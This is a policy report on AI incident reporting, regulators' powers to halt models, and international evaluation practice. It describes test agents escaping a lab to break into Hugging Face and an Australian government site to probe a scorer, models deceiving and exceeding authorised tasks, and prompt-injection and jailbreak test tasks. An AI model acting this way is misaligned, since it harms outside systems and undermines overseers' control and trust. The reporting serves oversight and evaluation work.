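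The size of the model could matter too. California's law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says this threshold left the incident outside regulation. The EU presumes that its duty applies from 10^25 operations. Even in the EU, lawyers could dispute whether the duty covers a research model that OpenAI never put on the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, also took part in the attack.

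An earlier report could have mattered much more. If the law had required one within 72 hours of the 27 June alert, a regulator would have had it by 30 June, 11 days before agents broke into Hugging Face. But at that point the problem was still inside OpenAI's network and had harmed nobody, and none of the three laws clearly covers such a near miss.

The Australian breach is a better case for deadlines, because OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August, the European code's five days on 17 August and California's 15 days on 27 August. OpenAI sent its first notice on 10 September. It said it had spent the time checking what had happened and what information the agent had reached, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government Website, Albanese Says*. That is a good reason to delay a full account, but the website's owner could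 have used a short warning in August.

The laws as written would probably not have required that warning. A breach of a statistics portal, with no patient records taken, falls well below California's reporting threshold and probably below Europe's. Even if the breach had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to tell officials in California, New York or Brussels, not the Australian agency whose website its agent had entered. To cover this case, a law would have to require companies to report any unauthorised access to an outside system to both the system's owner and the regulator.

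A proposed American law would do even less to bring incidents to light. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July, would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That exception would have excluded most of the 2026 break-ins, though the sponsors cited the Hugging Face case in support of the bill. They had drafted it before either company disclosed the breach.

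### When the report arrives

Agencies need staff and a plan to receive reports. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

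Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained publicly that OpenAI had taken far too long. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that a minister, Katy Gallagher, admitted the government could handle the inbox better, since it also attracted hoaxes. Of the 98 days between the breach and the public announcement, OpenAI took up to 55 to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the government accounted for the last 14.

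California at least has a dedicated channel for reporting incidents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidential reports, so an outside researcher or a hacked company can report an incident that the developer has missed or kept quiet about.

### Warning others and telling the public

When OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that one of its tests had escaped, other companies learned that theirs might have too. Anthropic checked its own tests, disclosed three cases nine days later, and urged other laboratories to do the same. A confidential report to a regulator could have had this effect only if the regulator had passed the warning on. This is the best practical argument for publishing some details early, even when they are incomplete.

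Early explanations can be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation after finding that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that their surroundings were real. It said it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. A reporting system therefore needs a quick first notice followed by corrections, and readers should treat the first stated cause as provisional.

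Companies also decide that some events are not worth disclosing. In the spring, OpenAI agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. Outside researchers reconstructed the episode from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. Its officials had known about the posts and chosen not to disclose them, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

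On 16 September OpenAI announced a voluntary system for disclosing cases of misalignment. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports targets of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed deadline, so the cases that matter most to outsiders can take the longest. OpenAI published six reports that day but left out the Australian breach, which it had known about for at least a month.

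Public databases depend on disclosures like these. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find news articles about AI harms and group those that describe the same event. The AI Incident Database also collects public reports, mostly of harm from systems already in use. These databases are open to everyone, cover many countries and do not require companies to file anything, so they are useful for spotting common kinds of harm.

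Counts from the public databases are much less reliable as a measure of how often incidents happen. Journalists write more about famous companies and dramatic events, and less about near misses or places where few reporters work. Their reports can also appear long after the event. In September 2026 the press reported a rogue file upload from October 2025, the January Claude incident, the spring wiki posts and the June breach in Australia. On a chart based on press dates, these would look like a sudden wave. A legal register could record when each event happened and when the company found it, but if officials publish only annual totals, researchers cannot use those dates to correct the public databases.

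### Outside investigators

Three days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing calls for a fuller account, including from Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI brought in the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, and three investigators spent a total of six days at its offices. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and some 700 had joined the attack.

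OpenAI (2026) first said in July that the models broke in to get the answers to their test, but METR later found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed their motive for breaking in.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information except the basic terms of the work. METR said that, apart from the removals noted in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its editing decisions.

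The larger gap was that METR did not examine how OpenAI had detected and handled the incident, so no independent public account explains why staff let the run continue on 27 June. A regulator would particularly want to know this, because it concerns the company's judgement more than the model's behaviour.

Anthropic agreed to broader terms for its own incidents, giving METR an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and permission to hear confidential information from employees. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, including work to trace the behaviour back to particular training runs. A shorter first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

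Both investigations still needed the company's consent. One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, with legislation to compel it if companies refuse. The comparison is a good one, because crash investigators do not need an airline's consent and the airline cannot edit their report.

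### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who can report an incident that their company has decided to ignore. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff to escalate safety concerns that colleagues have not dealt with, and it forbids retaliation. This could help an engineer reach a senior manager, but it is less useful when senior managers decided to ignore the incident.

SB 53 adds legal protection for employees who raise concerns. It requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and bars them from punishing covered employees for taking concerns to the state attorney general or federal authorities. The law covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial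 danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

A member of the team that saw the message board in May would have struggled to meet that test. The agents had broken rules inside a research network, and a danger of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would have seemed remote. Other employment laws might have helped, but the team member would have needed a lawyer to find out whether they did.

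## Who can delay, restrict or stop a deployment

An incident report or a bad test result affects a deployment only if someone with authority acts on it. On 12 June 2026, the US government cut off access to two of Anthropic's newest models in one evening. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order under export-control law. CAISI, the government's testing body, had no power to cut off access itself.

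AISI and CAISI can only advise, and in early December 2026 only a few public bodies could overrule a company at any stage of a model's life.

| Stage | Who decides by default | Who could overrule the company |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company | No regulator directly; the EU requires notice when a model passes its computing threshold |
| Internal use | The company | The US Commerce Department, for foreign staff |
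| Limited release | The company, which picks the customers | The Commerce Department, for foreign users |
| General release and later changes | The company | The European Commission, within the EU; the Commerce Department, for foreign users |
| Withdrawal | The company, unless it has published the weights | The same two bodies |

Lawyers dispute how far the Commerce Department's power reaches. A court could also order a company to stop, if someone sues and wins.

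### The European Union

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information. If these do not settle whether a company is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, Article 92 lets it test the model. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, and bring in independent experts.

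The Commission's strongest powers are in Article 93, which lets it require a company to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be a serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The office may talk to the company first, and the Commission can make the company's commitments binding. A company that refuses to provide information or access, or to take a required measure, faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge the fines in the EU's Court of Justice.

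The AI Office can therefore test a model and start a process that removes it from sale, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do. But the process has several steps, and a dangerous model could spread before it is complete. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it gives regulators little power over a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories. A company can also avoid a recall by not selling in Europe. The best-known restrictions of 2026 came from the US government and the companies themselves, not the EU.

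### The American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 give the states much less power. Their main tool is the safety framework, a document in which a large developer explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. California and New York also require developers to publish summaries of their test results, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The maximum fine for a first violation of New York's law is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

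None of the three laws requires a company to get state approval before releasing a model. A state can penalize a company that publishes no framework or violates the one it published. But each company writes its own framework, and if the framework openly accepts a high level of risk, the state has little to enforce under these laws.

Eight states suing OpenAI want a judge to halt its testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on the blog thezvi.

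### The June 2026 order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

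Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way round the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch.

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. This one required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's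 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the letter the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

For legal authority, Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person in the world.

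It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A user receives answers but never the weights or source code. The Commerce Department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department has none now.

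The government could reply that giving a foreign laboratory access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because the laboratory can ask the model enough questions to train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The export rules do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it. They also exempt finished software from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code.

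One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Three days later, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). He lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back.

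The evidence for the order looks thin, though most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the exploit from Amazon's report. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

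CAISI's part in the decision is unclear. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the fix and thought them extraordinarily strong both times. CAISI may have considered the model too dangerous even with strong safeguards, or Lutnick may have given its views little weight. His letter contained no details of the security concern.

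The order shows that a government can stop a released model within days if it already has a security power it can use. The testing bodies had no such power, and Kessler confirmed that other agencies did not have to approve the letter. But export control is a poor tool for most AI risks because it depends on who the user is. It would not stop an American criminal from misusing a model, or a model from escaping a laboratory staffed by Americans. In June it cut off everyone only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A company that checks passports could have kept serving Americans.

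### Findings that changed a release

| Model | Who found the problem | Who decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent (2025) | CAISI | OpenAI | OpenAI fixed two security flaws |
| GPT-5 (2025) | AISI | OpenAI | OpenAI fixed the flaws before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Selected organisations only |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Amazon | The Commerce Secretary | Fable offline for 18 days; Mythos partly restored after 14 |
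| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI shelved the model |

Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. About two months later, in June, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, after doubling its safeguards staff in the month before. The finding therefore led Anthropic to delay general access to this level of ability while it built protections, but not to withhold it permanently.

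Nobody outside Anthropic could have made it delay deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a voluntary framework, and its change log shows five new versions between February and July 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes so fast, but it also means outsiders cannot rely on a limit still being in the policy when a model reaches it.

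OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, is a clearer case of a company giving something up. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI had a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale in November, so the decision set it back by only weeks.

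The institutes' successes have consisted of getting companies to fix flaws. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. AISI's work on GPT-5 also led to fixes. Companies have little reason to resist making fixes, because they can still launch roughly on time. The June order is the only case in which an institute's finding may have taken a model off the market, and that depends on whether Kessler was right to credit CAISI.

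### Proposals for a power to block

Anthropic called for a legal power to block dangerous models shortly before the government took two of the company's own models offline. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares powerful models to aircraft, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if they are badly designed. He would base the rules on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with compulsory testing and a government power to block or reverse releases.

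The company's detailed proposal, its *Advanced AI Framework*, is weaker than the analogy. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified it. Anthropic (2026) would instead have independent evaluators review a developer's risk reports regularly, without making each launch wait for a review. A government agency could act only if:

- the developer had not published the required reports or evaluations;
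- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access; or
- the developer's or the evaluator's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards on.

The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Under one of the framework's optional limits, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. If CAISI found a danger that an evaluator had missed, that finding would not be enough for the agency to act.

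There is a practical reason for AI oversight to fall short of aviation's. Aircraft inspectors check a fixed design against failures that engineers have studied for decades, while AI developers keep changing their models and users keep finding new ways round the safeguards. American regulators already oversee simpler AI in a similar way to aircraft. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, and that it can recall them or withdraw permission to sell them. But none of those devices used generative AI, and regulators can still assess how most of them work.

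**OpenAI's blueprint.** OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the same month, would give government no power to block a release. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before public release. CAISI would recommend changes, but the company would decide whether to make them. The company would also have to publish the findings and explain its response. The plan would make today's voluntary testing compulsory, and the publicity could embarrass a company that ignored a warning. It is odd, however, for a document that says democratic governments must set the rules to leave the final decision with the developer.

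The **FRONTIER Act** would create licensed outside verifiers and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model by emergency order. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026. Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The order could cover development and internal use as well as release, which matters because many of the break-ins of 2026 came from models being tested.

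Senators from both parties were working on their own draft in September. According to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), it included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would reserve blocking for models whose danger was both foreseeable and imminent, and large enough to kill or severely injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Even then, officials would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

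| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, directly or through a court | Missing or poor evaluations, or an evaluation that finds a significant risk of catastrophe | Overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer alone | The developer's own judgement | Overrides them on frontier safety |
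| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides them on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | Imminent danger above the $1 billion or 50-person line | Overrides similar laws and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

Safety campaigners were furious about the draft. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the judge would owe no deference to them or the Commerce Department. The judge would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model in use. In June Anthropic had listed both licensed evaluators and court enforcement among several options, but the draft included only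 court enforcement.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever used the power. He defended the threshold as a copy of California's but agreed that it was probably time to revisit it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the text.

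**A legal basis for AISI.** In November 2024 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. By July 2025 the government preferred to regulate most AI where people use it. A legal right to test models would not have let AISI stop a deployment. To allow that, Parliament would have to give somebody the authority to bar models from sale in Britain, and a British ban would matter less to an American company than losing its home market.

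### Would a power to block work?

The government could make a mistake, as it may have done with Fable 5. That decision was expensive for customers, but the government reversed it in 18 days. Failing to stop a dangerous model can be much harder to undo, especially if the company publishes the model's weights. This is the best reason to let officials act first and argue in court afterwards, as thezvi proposes. A false alarm would do less harm if the order were short and lapsed unless a judge confirmed it. Anthropic's June framework lists such an order as an option for imminent risks.

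Even if nobody makes a mistake, a staff shortage at the testing body could delay a model's release. OpenAI proposes a fixed deadline, after which the company may release the model without penalty if CAISI has not finished. But an administration that disliked testing could then defeat the law by underfunding CAISI. Without a deadline, the same shortage would unintentionally block the release. Allowing CAISI a single extension, which it would have to justify publicly, would reduce both problems.

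Strict rules can also protect large companies, because they can afford the lawyers. When Amodei published his proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic's framework partly addresses this criticism by covering only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. Small companies would have no new duties, but this means the rules would also exempt a small laboratory with one very dangerous model.

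**Political misuse.** This objection has the most evidence behind it. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* recounts that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its best models in June. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thought the draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But Bullock could see why someone who took safety seriously might still limit the emergency power, because a president could easily abuse that power against a company they disliked.

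Weakening the new power to block models would do little good if officials could still use existing powers to do the same thing. Cimino said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. In that case, a president who could not convince a judge could send another letter like Lutnick's. Business Today, however, reported that the draft would bar every other federal agency from halting a model on its own. The difference matters because a blocking law would protect companies from favouritism only if it replaced the informal route, or at least made officials meet the same standard when they used it.

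Rivals could also gain from a block, since Chinese developers would keep working while an American model was off sale. The best open models trailed the closed ones by about four months in 2026, so an 18-day suspension would use up around a seventh of that lead, and a six-month ban would use up all of it. This assumes that Chinese developers would continue at full speed, though they may partly depend on copying the Americans.

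### The Trump administration's case

President Trump regards AI as critical to competition with other countries and as an engine of the American stock market, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). On this view, rules that slow American companies would weaken the country and make its people poorer, and the companies should police themselves. Business Standard reported in September that Trump had also called worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme". Kessler made a narrower security argument to Congress, saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

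Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026) quotes Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they do not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

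Amodei accepts part of this case. He agrees that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that rules written before a danger is clear tend to impose useless paperwork and miss the real risk. He says this is why Anthropic asked only for transparency in earlier years. He thinks the argument stopped applying in 2026, when Mythos Preview made the danger to computer security clear.

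The administration's conduct also makes its position harder to defend. It used the strongest power that any government applied to a commercial frontier model that year, and Kessler warned companies that it could do so again. The administration therefore objects more to published rules than to state control. Discretion lets officials act quickly and keep secrets, but companies cannot prepare for a standard they have never seen, and Congress cannot check whether officials apply it consistently. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Kessler's committee, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply equally to all.

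### What Congress could pass

Passing a federal AI bill usually requires agreeing to override state laws, which divides people who otherwise want a federal bill. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the wider House package that includes the FRONTIER Act to be the best federal plan so far, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. Democrats have mostly resisted such overrides, while technology companies complain about having to follow several sets of rules.

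The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some members of both parties support compulsory safety rules for frontier developers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Trump can veto a bill until his term ends in January 2029. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

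## How institutes in different countries work together

Even if Washington or Brussels passed a law, each government would still have to find out for itself what a model can do. Nine countries and the European Union share part of that work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The Network has no power over companies, and its members mostly exchange methods for designing tests, running them and reporting the results.

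### From safety to measurement

Ten founding members launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the Network's *Mission Statement* (2024), they described themselves as technical organisations that would help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and would suggest ways to reduce them. Not all of them were safety institutes. The European member was a regulator, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* found that no African country had a dedicated institute in August 2025.

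The members took their present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. As coordinator, Britain leads the drafting of the Network's guidance but has no authority over the other members.

The Network's new name describes its activity rather than its aim. Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names earlier that year, and governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to measure a model. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* treated the change as one of mandate as well as name. But the Network's joint tests had been about method from the start, so the new name is probably more accurate. The drawback is that a body set up to measure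 models has no obvious reason to say how much danger is acceptable.

### One model, three scores

The Network ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025.

| Published | Models | Languages | Subjects | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of the three benchmarks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual ability | US, UK and Singapore |
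| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Safeguards against requests involving crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks | Singapore; Japan and Australia ran their own tests in one language each |
| July 2025 | Unnamed models, some open and some closed | 9, for fraud and leaks | Agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking | Singapore for fraud and leaks; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

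The first joint exercise shows most clearly why institutes get different scores for the same model. It tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published, so the testers did not need special access. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the testers knowingly used some benchmarks that were already too easy, because they wanted to learn how to test together.

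On a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the United States got a score of 96.4% and Singapore 89.9%. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

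The gap was larger on the reading test, although nobody had made a mistake. The test's score combined how much of the correct answer the model gave with how much of its response was correct.

| Team | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 |

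The British and American margins of error were 0.4 points or less, so chance cannot explain a 9.4-point difference. If a government had set a threshold at 80, the American team would have reported that the model had crossed it, and the other two teams would have reported that it had not.

The Network later addressed this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), which recommends that testers always score answers in the same way but choose prompts to suit their purpose. They should keep a prompt fixed to test whether it works better on one model than another, but tune it to a model to find the most that model can do. By that standard, the American score is the best of the three estimates of what Llama could do.

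### Graders who disagree

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and each institute supplied people to mark the answers in languages they knew. The safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) also found that marks depended on who gave them. The model gave similar answers in English and French to a question about disabling copyright enforcement, but the English marker thought the answer was too vague to act on and the French marker thought it was detailed enough. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot did not test for copyright violation in Canada, because the poet's copyright had expired there. Some Korean markers changed their minds when they reread an answer.

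An AI model also graded the answers, and its errors were more worrying. In one set of 800 Japanese answers, it passed 59 of the 111 that people had judged unacceptable, and it failed none that people had accepted. The Japanese team thought it was promising as a screening tool, but a safety screen should err towards flagging too many answers, because people can correct a false alarm but would never look at a dangerous answer it had passed.

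### What the institutes learned about agents

In the third exercise, Singapore's institute gave two models simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as creating a fake identity. In others, the agent had an innocent job, but a file it had to read contained planted instructions to send someone's money or data to a stranger. Others still were harmless jobs that an agent could easily mishandle, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

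The better model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the other passed about 23%. The best results in the earlier chatbot exercise reached about 99%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* contrasts the two and suggests that agents may be harder to make safe. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different.

The pass rate also mixed safety with competence. An agent could fail a harmless job either by leaking a password or by being unable to use its tools. On harmful tasks, incompetence could make an agent look safer. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents working in Farsi often began a harmful task but could not use the translated tools well enough to finish it. A government that saw only the low rate of completed harm could mistake this for a safeguard. The Canadian team expected agents to become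 less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it.

AISI led the hacking part. British, European and Australian teams ran two open models on 119 exercises, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had little effect on the success rate. When the teams took away the tool for running Python programs, for example, the models ran Python through another tool. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered the success rate of one model. The choice of exercises mattered most, since both models did far better on one set of exercises than on the other.

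The number of attempts also affects the reported result. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 exercises on some attempts and failed them on others. If a model solves an exercise on one attempt in five, a tester who reports the average gives a score of 20%, while one who counts any success in ten attempts has an 89% chance of recording the exercise as solved. Both measures are reasonable. Counting any success is useful for judging misuse, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one, while the average is more useful to a customer who wants the model to work every time.

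Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one exercise named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search of the logs found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. More capable models might have worked around these faults, but an institute that looked only at final scores would have underestimated both models.

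### The practices agreed in 2026

In February 2026, members published eight practices for automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model marks the answers. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* asks testers to:

- decide what they are testing for before they begin;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- match prompts and settings to the purpose of the test;
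- check for faults, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state how uncertain the results are and make the conditions realistic; and
- consider different languages and cultures.

A competent tester would already do most of this, so the list is more useful to officials, who can check a company's or contractor's report against it. Members did not agree on how much information testers should share, what to prioritize when money is short, or whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm.

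The Network's fuller guide followed in July and is meant mainly for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark's questions to tune prompts and keeping the rest for the final result.

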